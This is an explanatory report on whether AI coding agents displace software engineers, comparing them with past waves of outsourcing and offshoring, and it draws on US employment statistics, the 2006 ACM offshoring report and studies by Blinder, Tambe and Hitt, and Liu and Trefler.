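# Coding Agents and Software Engineering Jobs, Compared with Earlier Waves of Outsourcing

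## What would it mean for coding agents to displace software engineers?

Software engineers design, write, test and maintain computer programs. In the 2000s, the internet let employers in rich countries get part of this work done for less money by engineers in lower-wage countries, above all India. Since 2025, employers have had another cheaper option in coding agents, AI systems that take a software task and plan, write, run and test the code themselves. The first change raised fears that rich countries would lose software work. *International Trade* (2004), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cited private forecasts that 100,000 to 500,000 information technology jobs would be lost within a few years. Total software employment kept growing, though its make-up changed.

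Agents have revived the fear and have spread quickly. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for traces left by agents. They estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted an agent by February 2026. Whether this amounts to displacing engineers depends partly on what "displace" means, and people use the word for at least five different things.

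### Outsourcing, offshoring and AI tools

Outsourcing means paying another firm, at home or abroad, to do work that a company once did itself. Offshoring means moving work to another country, which a company can do without outsourcing by opening its own office there. GAO distinguished the two by ownership. An American bank that hires a firm in Ohio to maintain its software has outsourced the work. If it hires a firm in Bengaluru, it has outsourced and offshored the work, and if it opens its own office in Bengaluru, it has only offshored it.

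An office of that last kind is called a captive centre. In India it is now usually called a global capability centre, which the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, in *From Policy to Prosperity* (2025), defines as an offshore unit that a company sets up to serve its parent organisation. Nasscom-Zinnov's *The GCC Value Orbit* (2026), from India's software industry association and a consultancy, puts their number in India at 2,117, with 2.36 million staff, though many of those people do customer support or other office work. A contractor's office can become a captive centre under a "build-operate-transfer" contract, in which a vendor sets up the office, runs it and later hands it to the client. The same engineers can therefore work first for a contractor and then for a captive centre.

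AI tools for programming also come in two kinds. A coding assistant suggests or explains code while a person writes it. GitHub Copilot was the main one in large firms between 2023 and mid-2025, according to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026). It completed lines or whole functions that a developer had begun, and it answered questions about the code in a chat window.

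Robbes and colleagues define a coding agent as a language model "running in a loop with tool access". A surrounding program sends the model a description of the task. The model outputs a request to use a tool, for example to open a file, edit it or run the project's tests. The program carries out the request, sometimes after asking a person for permission, and sends the model the result along with the earlier exchange. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. Tests are important because their error messages give the model something to correct. A product's name may not identify which kind of tool it is, since Copilot, for example, began as an assistant and now has an agent too. Studies of the years before 2025 therefore mostly measure assistants, even when public discussion of those studies is about agents.

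### One small job, done three ways

Take a shop that sells shoes on its website and wants customers to be able to pay with a mobile wallet.

Writing the code is only one of many steps when an in-house team adds a new payment method. Somebody on the business side decides which wallet to accept and how refunds will work. A developer plans how the payment method will fit in with the order system and the accounts, then writes the code or has a programmer write it from her design. A tester tries what could go wrong, such as a declined payment, a customer who presses the button twice, or a connection that drops after the money has left. At a large firm, as Raymond and Dillon describe, the change must then pass review by other engineers, automated tests against the rest of the system and a scan for security holes before anyone approves its release.

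If the shop uses an offshore contractor, it first has to write a detailed specification, because the contractor's staff have never worked in the shop. The contractor's staff then write and test the code. The two sides exchange questions, often overnight, and the shop's remaining engineers review and release the result. Counting the specification and the extra checking, the job may well take more human hours in total than before, but it takes fewer hours in the shop's own country. The shop saves money because the contractor's wages are lower.

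With an agent, the developer types a paragraph that names the wallet and perhaps the part of the code to change. The agent finds the existing payment methods in the code, writes a new one on the same pattern, runs the tests, fixes what fails and submits a pull request, a proposed change for others to review. The developer can approve each action or come back when the agent has finished. People still choose the wallet, settle the refund rules and, if the shop insists on it, review the change. But they spend less time writing and testing code, and that work doesn't move to programmers abroad.

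### Five meanings of displacement

A claim that agents displace engineers may refer to any of the following:

- fewer human hours per task
- fewer entry-level hires
- lower pay
- fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been
- fewer jobs in total

Suppose the wallet job once took 60 hours of people's time and now takes 20. The agent has displaced 40 hours of human work, but no one has necessarily lost a job, because the developer can move to the next item on a long list. Vredenburgh and Wong (2026), in *Will AI replace coders…*, warn against inferring what will happen to work directly from what a model can do. They draw a comparison with virtual reality, which technology leaders once expected to transform offices. Firms adopted it mainly for training and design because of its cost, its poor fit with their existing systems and doubts about the return.

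Hiring can fall without more people leaving. Raymond and Dillon studied large firms that adopted Copilot because a scheduled contract review gave them the opportunity. A year later, these firms were hiring 29% fewer technical workers per quarter, roughly 39 instead of 55, with no change in departures or technical headcount. The drop in hiring was too small relative to the existing staff to show up in headcount within the year. A graduate looking for a first job could fairly call this displacement, though an engineer already employed at one of these firms might not have noticed it.

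Weaker demand could also show up in pay, if engineers keep their jobs but employers no longer have to pay as much for them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used the payroll records of millions of US workers and found that the adjustment so far has been in the number of people employed rather than in base pay. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which are a large part of what some software companies offer.

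People most often confuse the last two meanings, as they did in the debate over offshoring. GAO's *Offshoring of Services* (2005) distinguishes a company that moves its payroll work abroad, and so displaces workers at home, from one that keeps its staff at home but expands only abroad. The second company dismisses nobody, so the jobs it might have created at home never appear in a count of layoffs.

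A made-up example shows how the two meanings come apart. A country has 1,000 software engineers, each of whom completes 10 features a year.

| | Features per engineer | Features customers buy | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| In five years, without agents | 10 | 13,000 | 1,300 |
| In five years, with agents | 15 | 16,500 | 1,100 |

In this example, agents raise each engineer's output by half. Features become cheaper, so customers buy 16,500 of them instead of 13,000. Economists call the resulting increase in demand for workers a scale effect. Here it is large enough that the number of engineers still grows from 1,000 to 1,100, but without agents it would have grown to 1,300. It is therefore true both that software jobs are up and that there are 200 fewer of them because of agents. The total would have fallen below 1,000 if customers had bought fewer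 than 15,000 features, and agents would have increased employment relative to a world without them only if customers had bought more than 19,500.

Researchers can't observe the middle row of that table, so they have to estimate it, usually from a group of workers whom the technology has affected less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations, meaning those with many tasks that AI could do, was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less-exposed group, so the ratio of the first to the second fell to 0.81 of its starting level (0.89 / 1.10). The 19% is a gap between two groups, across many occupations besides software, and not the share of jobs that disappeared. Treating it as the effect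 of AI assumes that employment in the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The researchers make no causal claim, and they note that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT.

None of the five meanings covers the quality of the job. Coders interviewed by Vredenburgh and her colleague Marco Meyer worried about becoming "babysitters" for AI, checking output they had not written and did not fully understand. An engineer could keep the same position and salary but lose the work that made the job worthwhile.

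### Who counts as a software engineer

US official statistics have no separate category for software engineers. The Standard Occupational Classification, the government's list of occupations, includes "Software Engineer" among the job titles under software developers, according to a copy on the forecasting site Metaculus. Four of the classification's categories are relevant here.

Computer programmers write, modify and test code, working "from specifications drawn up by software and web developers or other individuals", according to the official definition reproduced in World of Taxonomy's *15-1251 Computer Programmers*. Software developers find out what users need and design the program. Some also write the code, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Testers plan and run the tests and report defects. Web developers create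 and maintain websites. The wallet job could employ all four, or one person who does everything. Developers are by far the largest group, with about 1.7 million jobs in 2024, compared with 121,200 for programmers. Median pay was $133,080 for developers and $98,670 for programmers.

The distinction between programmer and developer is loose. According to *Computer Programmers*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, their duties overlap in some businesses, and the bureau expects developers to take over some of the more skilled programming tasks in the coming decade. The committee that maintains the occupational classification places job titles by the activities involved, but whoever classifies jobs from payroll files or survey answers may have little more than the title to use.

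If a firm with ten programmers and ten developers renames all twenty "software engineer", the next year's figures may show ten programming jobs lost and ten developer jobs gained, although everyone is doing the same work. If the firm instead dismisses its ten programmers and hires ten new developers, the combined total stays the same even though ten people have lost their jobs. Adding the categories together therefore avoids mistaking new titles for job losses, but it can hide real losses in one category. How much of the fall in programmer jobs in the 2000s came from relabelling is still disputed.

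Private data companies group these occupations differently from official statistics. In Lightcast's labour-market data, the category *Computer Programmers* includes programmers, software developers and web developers, so it covers a very different group from the official count of programmers.

### What each kind of data counts and misses

Payroll records show who was paid, by which employer and how much, and they are available within weeks. The study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees under 70 each month, all at firms present in the data throughout from January 2021 to June 2026. This restriction keeps a change of payroll provider from looking like a mass layoff. It also excludes every company that failed during that period and every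 company founded after it began, including any start-up that has built its product with agents and a handful of engineers. Large firms are over-represented. About 30% of the sample lacks a job title, which the researchers fill in where they can from the same worker's record in another month.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a monthly series from ADP records, but cautions in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) that its sample does not represent the whole US labour market. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages draws on tax data and covers almost all US jobs. However, it sorts them by industry and place, not by occupation, so it counts a programmer at a bank only as a bank employee.

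The monthly Current Population Survey is a household survey that asks people about their own work, so it includes the self-employed, who held 6% of programming jobs in 2024. The employer survey behind the official wage figures omits them. The Current Population Survey also has separate codes for programmers, developers, testers and web developers, as the list at Unionstats shows. However, its samples of narrow groups are small. For example, it includes so few developers aged 22 to 25 that a handful of answers can change the results for that group.

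Job postings are the quickest but least precise sign of employers' demand for workers. One posting may lead to several hires or none, and firms fill some jobs internally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more openings that they have less intention of filling. How long postings stay up provides a partial check. In the Copilot study, postings fell but their duration did not change, which suggests that demand for workers weakened rather than that workers became harder to find.

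Online profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, let researchers follow people from job to job and see their seniority, education and employer together. Raymond and Dillon used profiles gathered by the data company Revelio Labs, whose coverage is best for large firms and for technical workers in North America and Europe, so the profiles are weaker evidence about offshore workers. Revelio's headcounts had a correlation of 0.76 with the employment that companies report in their annual filings, but the correlation was only 0.58 for yearly changes in employment, which a study of displacement needs to measure.

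Even within one source, AI can seem to have eliminated jobs when we count hires and created them when we count staff. Raymond and Dillon made a simple comparison of firms that ended up buying Copilot with firms that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The buyers' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to the others, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. Much of both changes came from the hiring boom of 2021, which ended before Copilot went on sale to companies. The buyers had hired heavily during the boom, then slowed their hiring and kept the people they had.

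## Did any wave of outsourcing shrink software employment?

Companies have moved software work elsewhere in four overlapping waves. They began giving it to domestic contractors in the late 1980s, sent some to India during the Year 2000 repairs of the late 1990s, sent much more offshore after the dot-com crash of 2000, and moved work to captive centres (offshore offices they own) in the 2010s. US software employment fell only during the wave that followed the crash, and by 2008 it had passed its earlier level in the household survey. The number of computer programmers fell in the same years but never recovered.

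Two official surveys, one of employers and one of households, cover most of this period. The early employer figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and the same tables for 2000 through 2004, with later counts for 2007 and 2022. For the household survey, FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has *Employed full time*, a count of programmers who are full-time employees, and a parallel series for developers. All figures below are in thousands, and a dash means this report has no comparable figure.

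| Year | Programmers (employer survey) | Developers (employer survey) | Programmers (household survey) | Developers (household survey) | Breaks in the categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 529 | 497 | – | – | |
| 2000 | 531 | 639 | 689 | 707 | |
| 2001 | 502 | 623 | 631 | 711 | |
| 2002 | 457 | 612 | 568 | 674 | |
| 2003 | 432 | 678 | 492 | 701 | New household categories, with earlier years recalculated |
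| 2004 | 412 | 744 | 516 | 757 | |
| 2007 | 395 | – | 485 | 872 | |
| 2010 | – | – | 429 | 973 | New employer codes, changed again in 2012 |
| 2015 | – | – | 450 | 1,287 | |
| 2019 | – | – | 425 | 1,714 | Employer survey combines developers and testers; household series for developers ends |
| 2022 | – | 1,535 | 422 | – | Employer survey lists 196,000 testers separately |

Until 2009, the official name for developers was "computer software engineers". The two surveys differ in whom they count, so their figures can't be compared. The difference between 1,714 in 2019 and 1,535 in 2022 is therefore not evidence that employment fell.

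In the household survey, the combined number of programmers and developers grew by 53% between 2000 and 2019. Programmers' share of that total fell from about half to a fifth.

### Contracting out at home

In the first wave, companies paid other American firms to run their computer centres and to write and maintain their software. This domestic contracting came before the turn to offshore service work, which the Congressional Research Service (2008) dates to the 2001 recession. A programmer who moved from a bank's payroll to a contractor's was still an American programmer, so this wave could reduce the national total only if contractors needed fewer people for the same work.

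*An Overview of Past and Projected Employment Changes* (Sargent, 2004) used household data to show that professional IT jobs grew from 1.2 million in 1990 to 2.5 million in 2000, or 7.2% a year, compared with 1.3% for all occupations. Employment in computer services, the contractors' own industry, grew even faster, from 531,000 in 1994 to 1,254,000 in 2000 (Bednarzik, 2005, *Restructuring information technology*). Some of those people had only changed employers, so the industry figures are a poor guide to how much software employment grew.

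Luker and Lyons (1997), in *Employment shifts in high-technology industries, 1988–96*, found a similar shift across research-intensive industries, where services accounted for all net job growth. Job growth in the engineering and software industries slowed in the early 1990s. Goodman (1996), an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, attributed this to many factors, including lower defence spending and software that automated more of the work. Software employment still grew strongly over the decade as a whole.

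In 1992 Edward Yourdon, a prominent writer on software methods, published *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*. "The American Programmer is about to share the fate of the dodo bird," he wrote. He expected massive unemployment among programmers, systems analysts and software engineers by the end of the decade. *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, an essay in Communications of the ACM from around 2000, reprints the passage. Yourdon thought foreign competitors would do to American programmers what Japanese carmakers had done to American car workers in the 1970s, and he explicitly ruled out automation as the cause.

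He later told the trade publication Datamation that his idea went back to a 1989 trip to India, where he met a large, well-educated, English-speaking workforce that cared about quality as well as price. According to SEGV's Slashdot review, *Rise & Resurrection of the American Programmer*, the book's premise was that North American programmers cost more, produced less and wrote worse software than programmers elsewhere.

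In 2000, unemployment was 2.0% among programmers and 1.7% among software engineers, according to Bednarzik. Yourdon was right that India would become a serious competitor, but wrong about when, and about how competition would affect the total number of software jobs. After the crash, he got "lots of phone calls" about his old predictions from journalists and unemployed programmers, he wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Didn't Say* (Yourdon, 2003). By then his forecast was much milder. He told Datamation that the worst effects would fall on the bottom 10% to 20% of the workforce.

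### The Year 2000 repairs

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so 2000 would look the same as 1900. Companies had to find and correct the date calculations, sometimes in decades-old code, before the end of 1999. The work was tedious but easy to specify and test, which suited remote contractors, and Indian firms took on a good deal of it. They did some of it in the United States. Yourdon told Datamation that many outsourcing companies used to send part of their staff there, before tighter visa rules made it more profitable to bring the work to India.

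American employers at the time complained that they had too few programmers. In 1998 GAO cited an official estimate that the country would need about 1.3 million additional IT workers between 1996 and 2006 to fill new jobs and replace people leaving the field. The essay in Communications of the ACM describes considerable shortages in the late 1990s that showed no sign of easing after the repairs ended. In the employer survey, the number of programmers hardly changed between 1999 and 2000, while the number of software engineers rose from 496,630 to 639,250.

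Software employment grew in this wave too. So few programmers were available in the United States that much of the work sent abroad probably didn't displace anyone. But the repairs were needed only once, and Sargent lists their end among the likely causes of the job losses that followed.

### After the dot-com crash

According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2001 recession pushed employers to cut costs at a time when fast, cheap data links had become widely available. CRA's *ACM Job Study* lists the findings of a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, including that standardised work went abroad first.

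This is the only wave that coincided with a clear fall in US software employment. The combined number of programmers and software engineers fell by 8.6% between 2000 and 2002 in the employer survey, and by 14.5% between 2000 and 2003 in the household survey. In Bednarzik's figures, unemployment among programmers rose to 6.4% in 2003 and was still 5.8% a year later. Among software engineers, it peaked at 5.2% and then dropped to 3.3%.

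Sargent names six likely causes of the decline besides offshoring: the dot-com bust, the end of the Year 2000 work, the attacks of September 2001, a cut in corporate spending on IT, the recession and rising productivity. He regards the effect of each as uncertain.

Bednarzik found that makers of computers and communications equipment accounted for 70% of the jobs that the IT industries lost between 2000 and 2004. The offshoring of programming can't explain those losses, but it could explain some of the drop in computer services employment, which fell from 1,254,000 to 1,148,000.

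*Offshoring in the Service Sector* (2004), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that service occupations at risk of offshoring lost 1.5% of their jobs between 2000 and 2002, while low-risk ones lost 0.3%. The difference is consistent with an effect of offshoring, but the at-risk occupations included computing jobs, which the crash would have hit anyway.

The most direct evidence comes from a government survey of layoffs of 50 or more people, which in 2004 began recording whether the employer had moved the work. From January to September of that year, it counted 40,727 job losses in layoffs where the work had moved, and about 10,600 of them (26%) involved a move abroad. These figures cover all industries and omit smaller layoffs and jobs that companies created abroad instead of at home.

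Economists and consultants therefore estimated the loss indirectly. Most of the estimates Bednarzik collected are between 34,000 and 72,000 jobs a year, although some cover services other than IT. One much higher estimate, 500,000 a year, includes all jobs lost in vulnerable industries and is not adjusted for the recession. Bednarzik concluded that offshoring was happening "but not to a great extent".

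That is fair if the comparison is with a workforce of 4.5 million. It is less reassuring next to the net fall of 223,000 in IT occupations between 2000 and 2004, recorded in the same household data. Losses of 34,000 to 72,000 a year would total 136,000 to 288,000 over four years. Offshoring probably ran below those rates at the start of the period, and some of the people affected would have found other IT jobs. Even so, it could have been a substantial part of the contraction, though the estimates are too rough to confirm this.

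### The dispute over the 2004 figures

The ACM set up its task force in 2004, when many students and parents had come to believe that computing jobs were all going to Asia. Its report, *Globalization and Offshoring of Software* (Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi, February 2006), estimated that offshoring took 2% to 3% of the IT workforce's jobs a year, but said the United States still had more IT jobs than at the height of the boom. The ACM's count for May 2004 was 3,156,440 jobs, 17% more than in 1999 and 5% more than in 2000 (Morgan, 2006, *Monster ACM Report Says Offshoring Ain't So Bad*).

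Total employment could still grow despite a loss of 2% to 3% a year, because that figure doesn't subtract the jobs created. On the ACM's count, the loss amounts to 63,000 to 95,000 jobs a year. If employers had created no new jobs, that rate would have removed 18% to 26% of the workforce in a decade. But they did create jobs, and Salon's *The data on software jobs* (2006) quotes David Patterson, then the ACM's president, as writing that IT employment had grown by 8% in the latest year.

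The evidence for this rate is weak. The task force acknowledged that nearly all such estimates came from consulting firms. Its summary gives 2% to 3% as the loss to date, whereas the New York Times story that CRA quotes gives it as the likely rate over the following decade. Morgan also objected that the total for 2004 might have been higher still without outsourcing, a possibility that job counts alone cannot confirm or rule out.

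Norman Matloff, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, and a well-known critic of offshoring and work visas, attacked the report the day after its release. In *self-serving study reaches preordained conclusions* (Matloff, 2006), he accused the ACM of serving university departments that were alarmed at losing students. He also made several objections to the numbers, most of which can be checked against the employer survey.

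He argued that using 1999 as the base year made later employment look better, because employment had peaked in 2000 and 2001 at about 30% above the 1999 level. He was right about software engineers, whose number in the survey rose 29% from 1999 to 2000. Employment in all computer and mathematical occupations rose 12%. The base year still matters a lot for this larger group, because its employment in May 2004 was 11% higher than in 1999 but 0.6% lower than in 2000.

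The ACM's total for 2004 was 5% above 2000 because, as Matloff noticed, it included a category missing from the earlier data. The 2004 tables list 130,420 "computer specialists, all other", a line that does not appear in the tables for 1999 and 2000. Such workers did exist in 2000, since the official total for the group that year is about 195,000 higher than the sum of the occupations listed under it. Counting them only in 2004 therefore makes existing jobs look new. Without the category, the ACM's total for 2004 falls to about 3,026,000, roughly 1% above 2000 and 12% above 1999, so IT employment had recovered to just above its 2000 level.

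Matloff also complained that the count included computer support jobs, which he considered unsuitable for computer science graduates. Removing them strengthens the ACM's case, because support jobs fell between 2000 and 2004, while the other eight computing occupations that appear in both years' tables grew by 3.5%.

Matloff's most serious objection concerned job titles. The ACM reported 50% more software engineers than in 1999. Matloff replied that the number of programmers had fallen by almost the same amount, because the industry was renaming programmers as engineers ("same job, different names"). He concluded that there had been no increase.

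This is wrong if we measure from 1999, because the number of engineers rose by 247,280, more than twice the fall of 116,510 in programmers. It fits the totals well if we measure from 2000, with 118,640 fewer programmers and 104,660 more engineers. More than half of the ACM's 50% rise in engineers came between 1999 and 2000, when the number of programmers barely changed. The number of engineers rose 29% in that year, which is a lot even for a boom and may partly reflect a change in how employers classified their staff.

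Renaming can't be the whole explanation, even counting from 2000, because it would have left the combined total unchanged. Between 2000 and 2002 both occupations shrank, programmers by 73,410 jobs and engineers by 27,450, a combined loss of about 100,000. Over the next two years engineers gained 132,110 jobs while programmers lost another 45,230. Even if all those lost programming jobs had been retitled as engineering jobs, about 87,000 of the engineering jobs would still have been new.

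The household survey fits Matloff's renaming theory less well. Between 2000 and 2004, it shows 173,000 fewer full-time programmers and only 50,000 more developers, so renaming could account for less than a third of the lost programming jobs. On these figures, programmers fared worse than either the ACM or Matloff's theory implied.

Finally, Matloff argued that many of the jobs had gone to foreign workers on temporary visas. He cited the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which found that such workers had taken half of the new computing jobs in 1999. The occupational tables don't record visa status, so they can't confirm or refute this. The claim matters to unemployed American programmers, but visa holders working in the US still count toward US employment.

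Later figures favour the ACM in only one of the two surveys. *IT Job Prospects and Salaries on the Rise* (2007), from the ACM's policy committee, USACM, put IT employment in May 2006 at 10% above its 2000 level, this time using the peak as the base. Even if the extra category, which added about four points in 2004, also raised this figure, some growth remains. Four years after the report he helped to lead, Vardi argued in *Globalization and Offshoring of Software Revisited* that employment had recovered completely by 2005 and that offshoring had no measurable effect on the total. But the household survey, in another FRED series, shows 2,935,000 full-time computer and mathematical workers in 2006, still 4% fewer than in 2000. Programmers and developers together did not pass their 2000 level in that survey until 2008.

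This wave, then, reshaped the occupation and was accompanied by a temporary contraction. For programmers alone the contraction was permanent.

### Captive centres in the 2010s

In the fourth wave, more companies opened their own offices in India instead of hiring contractors there. The work also became more demanding. Vardi described competition as "moving up the skill ladder", with new research laboratories in India and China.

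A captive centre can expand without layoffs at home, so if this wave held back US employment, the effect would show up as slow growth in the jobs that companies could most easily have placed abroad. But the number of developers in the household survey rose 76%, from 973,000 in 2010 to 1,714,000 in 2019. The number of programmers stayed almost flat, at 429,000 in 2010 and 425,000 in 2019.

Government forecasters had expected this kind of split. *Computer Software Engineers and Computer Programmers*, an official guide to careers, projected that programmer employment would decline by 3% between 2008 and 2018 and that software engineers would be among the fastest-growing occupations. The number of full-time programmers fell by 9% over that decade, and the number of developers rose by 69%.

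The number of software developers grew in the 2010s, though it might have grown even faster without the captive centres. Why demand rose so strongly is a separate question from how many jobs moved.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The most widely quoted forecast of the 2000s came from Forrester, a market research firm, which predicted in November 2002 that 3.3 million US service jobs would move offshore by 2015. The forecast covered services of all kinds, though people often took it to be about software. In a 2004 follow-up, Forrester put the IT part at 542,000 jobs, or about 50,000 a year, according to Bednarzik.

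That is around 12% of the people who worked in IT occupations in 2004, spread over more than a decade. It is also fewer jobs a year than the ACM's 2% to 3% implies, although the ACM's report criticised Forrester for not explaining its methods. The number was alarming partly because people had nothing to compare it with. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007) called Forrester's revised figure of 3.4 million "very small" in a workforce of over 140 million.

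Nobody can say whether Forrester's forecast was right, because no official series counts the jobs that companies have moved abroad. Software employment grew up to 2015, so the many people who inferred from the forecast that the profession would shrink were wrong. The forecast itself could still have been right, because it covered only jobs moving abroad and not jobs created.

Alan Blinder, an economist at Princeton, asked instead how many jobs companies could move, whether or not they ever would. His test was whether a worker could deliver the service electronically over a long distance with little or no loss of quality. Writing computer code passes that test, unlike driving a taxi. He scored 817 occupations on a scale up to 100, largely by his own judgement, after an attempt to derive the scores mechanically from job descriptions failed. Computer programmers and data entry keyers shared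 the top score.

Blinder used this method to estimate that between 22% and 29% of US jobs were potentially offshorable or would be within a decade or two. He stated in the paper's abstract that he was not estimating how many would actually be offshored, and he expected the number to be much smaller. Later writers have often wrongly treated his range as a failed prediction of job losses. Testing his ranking is still useful because companies might first move the jobs that are easiest to offshore.

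In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) matched Blinder's offshorability scores to census data on 414 occupations and checked whether the more offshorable ones had grown more slowly over the following decade. He found no statistically significant relationship, whether or not he gave large occupations more weight, and the result held when he excluded the jobs that Blinder had considered impossible to move. The share of people who worked from home had risen in the offshorable occupations, which Ozimek interpreted as companies using the new technology to hire remote workers within the United States.

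Job counts for the highest-scoring occupations are consistent with this. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen*, a blog post quoting the New York Times on the study, reports that 15 of the 26 "highly offshorable" occupations with data had grown and 11 had shrunk. Together, the 26 had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years.

Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, which runs an online marketplace for remote freelancers, and the conclusion that remote work is good for American workers suits its business. But the employment data and Blinder's scores are public, so anyone can repeat the main test. The test's design is a bigger limitation. Blinder warned that his scores only rank occupations and that the distance between two scores has no meaning, but a regression on the scores treats those distances as meaningful. The test also starts in 2007, after the years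 when programmers lost the most jobs.

A result for 414 occupations tells us little about any one of them. The number of actuaries, whom Blinder also considered vulnerable, kept growing, and that growth can offset another occupation's decline in the overall result. In the household survey, the number of full-time programmers, who had the highest score on Blinder's scale, fell 13% between 2007 and 2017, while the number of developers rose 65%.

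## Which software workers lost work to offshoring?

The number of software jobs in the US recovered after the dot-com crash, but the people who had lost work often did not benefit. Programmers who coded to other people's specifications did worst. There is weaker evidence that older workers and contractors paid by the hour also lost more than most.

*Now IT's Personal* (Tambe and Hitt, 2012) lists official job counts alongside Blinder's scores for how easily each occupation could move abroad. Most of those occupations are below.

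| Occupation | Change in jobs, 2001 to 2006 | Thousands of jobs in 2001 | Thousands of jobs in 2006 | Blinder's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers, applications | +31% | 362 | 473 | 74 |
| Software engineers, systems | +26% | 262 | 329 | 74 |
| Database administrators | +5% | 104 | 110 | 75 |
| Systems analysts | 0% | 448 | 446 | 92 |
| Programmers | −21% | 502 | 396 | 100 |
| Data entry keyers | −27% | 405 | 296 | 100 |

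We would expect this pattern if offshoring took the jobs that were easiest to move. But the crash and new software could have hurt the same occupations, so Tambe and Hitt also compared firms that had moved work to India with firms that had not.

### Firms with captive centres

No official data linked a firm's staff abroad to the jobs it kept at home, so Tambe and Hitt used data from two websites. They drew about a million profiles from a professional networking site in late 2006, and counted a listed US company as having a captive centre if it had at least one IT worker in India. They then used the job histories of about 500,000 US IT workers on a careers site to measure the mix of occupations at each firm from 1995 to 2006.

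They classed a job as tradable, meaning that someone far away could do it with little loss, if it scored 92 or more on Blinder's scale. Programmers and systems analysts met that cutoff, but software engineers did not.

Tradable jobs fell from 44% of the US-based IT workforce in 1995 to 36% in 2006 in firms with captive centres, while they rose from 45% to 48% in other firms. The fall was 8 percentage points, or almost a fifth of the original share, although Tambe and Hitt's abstract describes it as "8%". They still found a gap of about 8 points between the two groups after adjusting for industry, firm size and the workers' education and experience.

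The share of tradable jobs can fall without any jobs being lost. A firm with 44 tradable jobs out of 100 IT jobs could reach 36% by cutting eight of them and hiring eight people for other work, or by keeping all 44 and growing its IT staff to 122. Tambe and Hitt acknowledge that their method can't show how offshoring changed the absolute demand for any skill.

Renaming programmers as software engineers would also lower a firm's tradable share. Tambe and Hitt got similar results when they repeated the test with the cut-off at 85 and then 75, but software engineers scored 74, so they counted as non-tradable both times. Still, the tradable share rose in firms without captive centres, so renaming could explain the gap only if firms with centres in India were much more likely to adopt the new titles.

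Tambe and Hitt found little sign that these firms had already planned to cut their programming staff and opened an Indian office as part of the same plan. A firm's mix of jobs in 1990 was a poor predictor of whether it later offshored. They also looked at firms whose staff needed security clearances, since such firms can give secret work to an American contractor but can't send it to India. Among computing and business services firms, tradable jobs made up 47% of IT staff at those with a lot of secret work and 38% at the others. This suggests that the jobs went abroad rather than to other American firms.

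However, only about 7% of the 864 firms in the 2006 sample had a captive centre. That is roughly 60 firms, most of them large, so the finding has a narrow base. The effect came mainly from companies that use software to run some other business. For computing and business services firms alone, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether there was an effect.

Contractors may have lost more work than permanent staff, because they do more of the pure programming and firms can let them go cheaply. The data did not identify contractors, so Tambe and Hitt used hourly pay as a stand-in. In 2006 the hourly share of IT staff was 2 to 3 percentage points lower in firms with captive offshore centres, equivalent to about a sixth of their hourly workers. This difference was only borderline significant, and a comparison over time gave a result in the same direction that fell just short of significance.

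### Workers who said offshoring had displaced them

Tambe and Hitt's earlier paper, *How Offshoring Affects IT Workers* (2010), used two surveys from late 2007, one of about 3,000 hiring managers and one of 6,704 full-time employees. About 8% of the IT workers said that offshoring had displaced them at some point, compared with 4% of all workers. If most offshoring began in 2000, that is about 1% a year, well below the ACM's estimate of 2% to 3%. Ordinary staff turnover in IT was 10% to 15% a year.

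The 8% probably excludes some of the worst cases, because the survey covered only people who had a full-time job in 2007, not programmers who were still out of work or had given up looking. On the other hand, some of the 8% had moved to a different job with the same employer. This was more likely for people whose old job involved a lot of personal contact.

Among IT workers, age was the only characteristic that clearly predicted displacement, with older workers at greater risk. This may be partly because workers were asked whether offshoring had *ever* displaced them, and a 24-year-old had been in the workforce for only a year or two.

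### Moves to worse-paid occupations

The best evidence on what happened to people after they lost this kind of work covers white-collar service work of all kinds, not just software. In *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, Liu and Trefler (2011) used the Current Population Survey, which returns to the same addresses a year later. They matched answers from 1996 to 2007 to see whether a person had changed occupation, become unemployed or taken a pay cut. They then linked each occupation to US imports of the corresponding service from China and India.

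They called a move "downward" if the new occupation paid less on average than the old one, after adjusting for differences in workers' education, experience and so on. They estimated that ten years of rising imports had these effects:

- The share of workers who moved down in a given year rose from 20% to 23.4%, an increase of 17%.
- Moves up rose by about 4%, which was not statistically significant.
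- The share who became unemployed rose by 0.9 percentage points, from 3.8% to 4.7%.
- People who stayed in their occupation earned 2.3% less than they otherwise would have.

Software workers may have fared worse than these averages. Liu and Trefler calculated the effects for imports growing at about 20% a year, the rate for business, professional and technical services, but imports of computer and information services from China and India grew at about 43% a year.

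The estimate for downward moves depends heavily on how quickly imports are assumed to affect workers. With one-year changes in imports, the increase was only 0.7 points, and growing US service exports to the two countries more than offset it. With seven-year changes, the increase was 3.9 points. Liu and Trefler preferred the seven-year changes because trade figures vary a lot from year to year and firms take time to reorganise, which seems reasonable. But when they left out the trade data and compared tradable with non-tradable occupations, the gap in downward moves barely changed over the decade.

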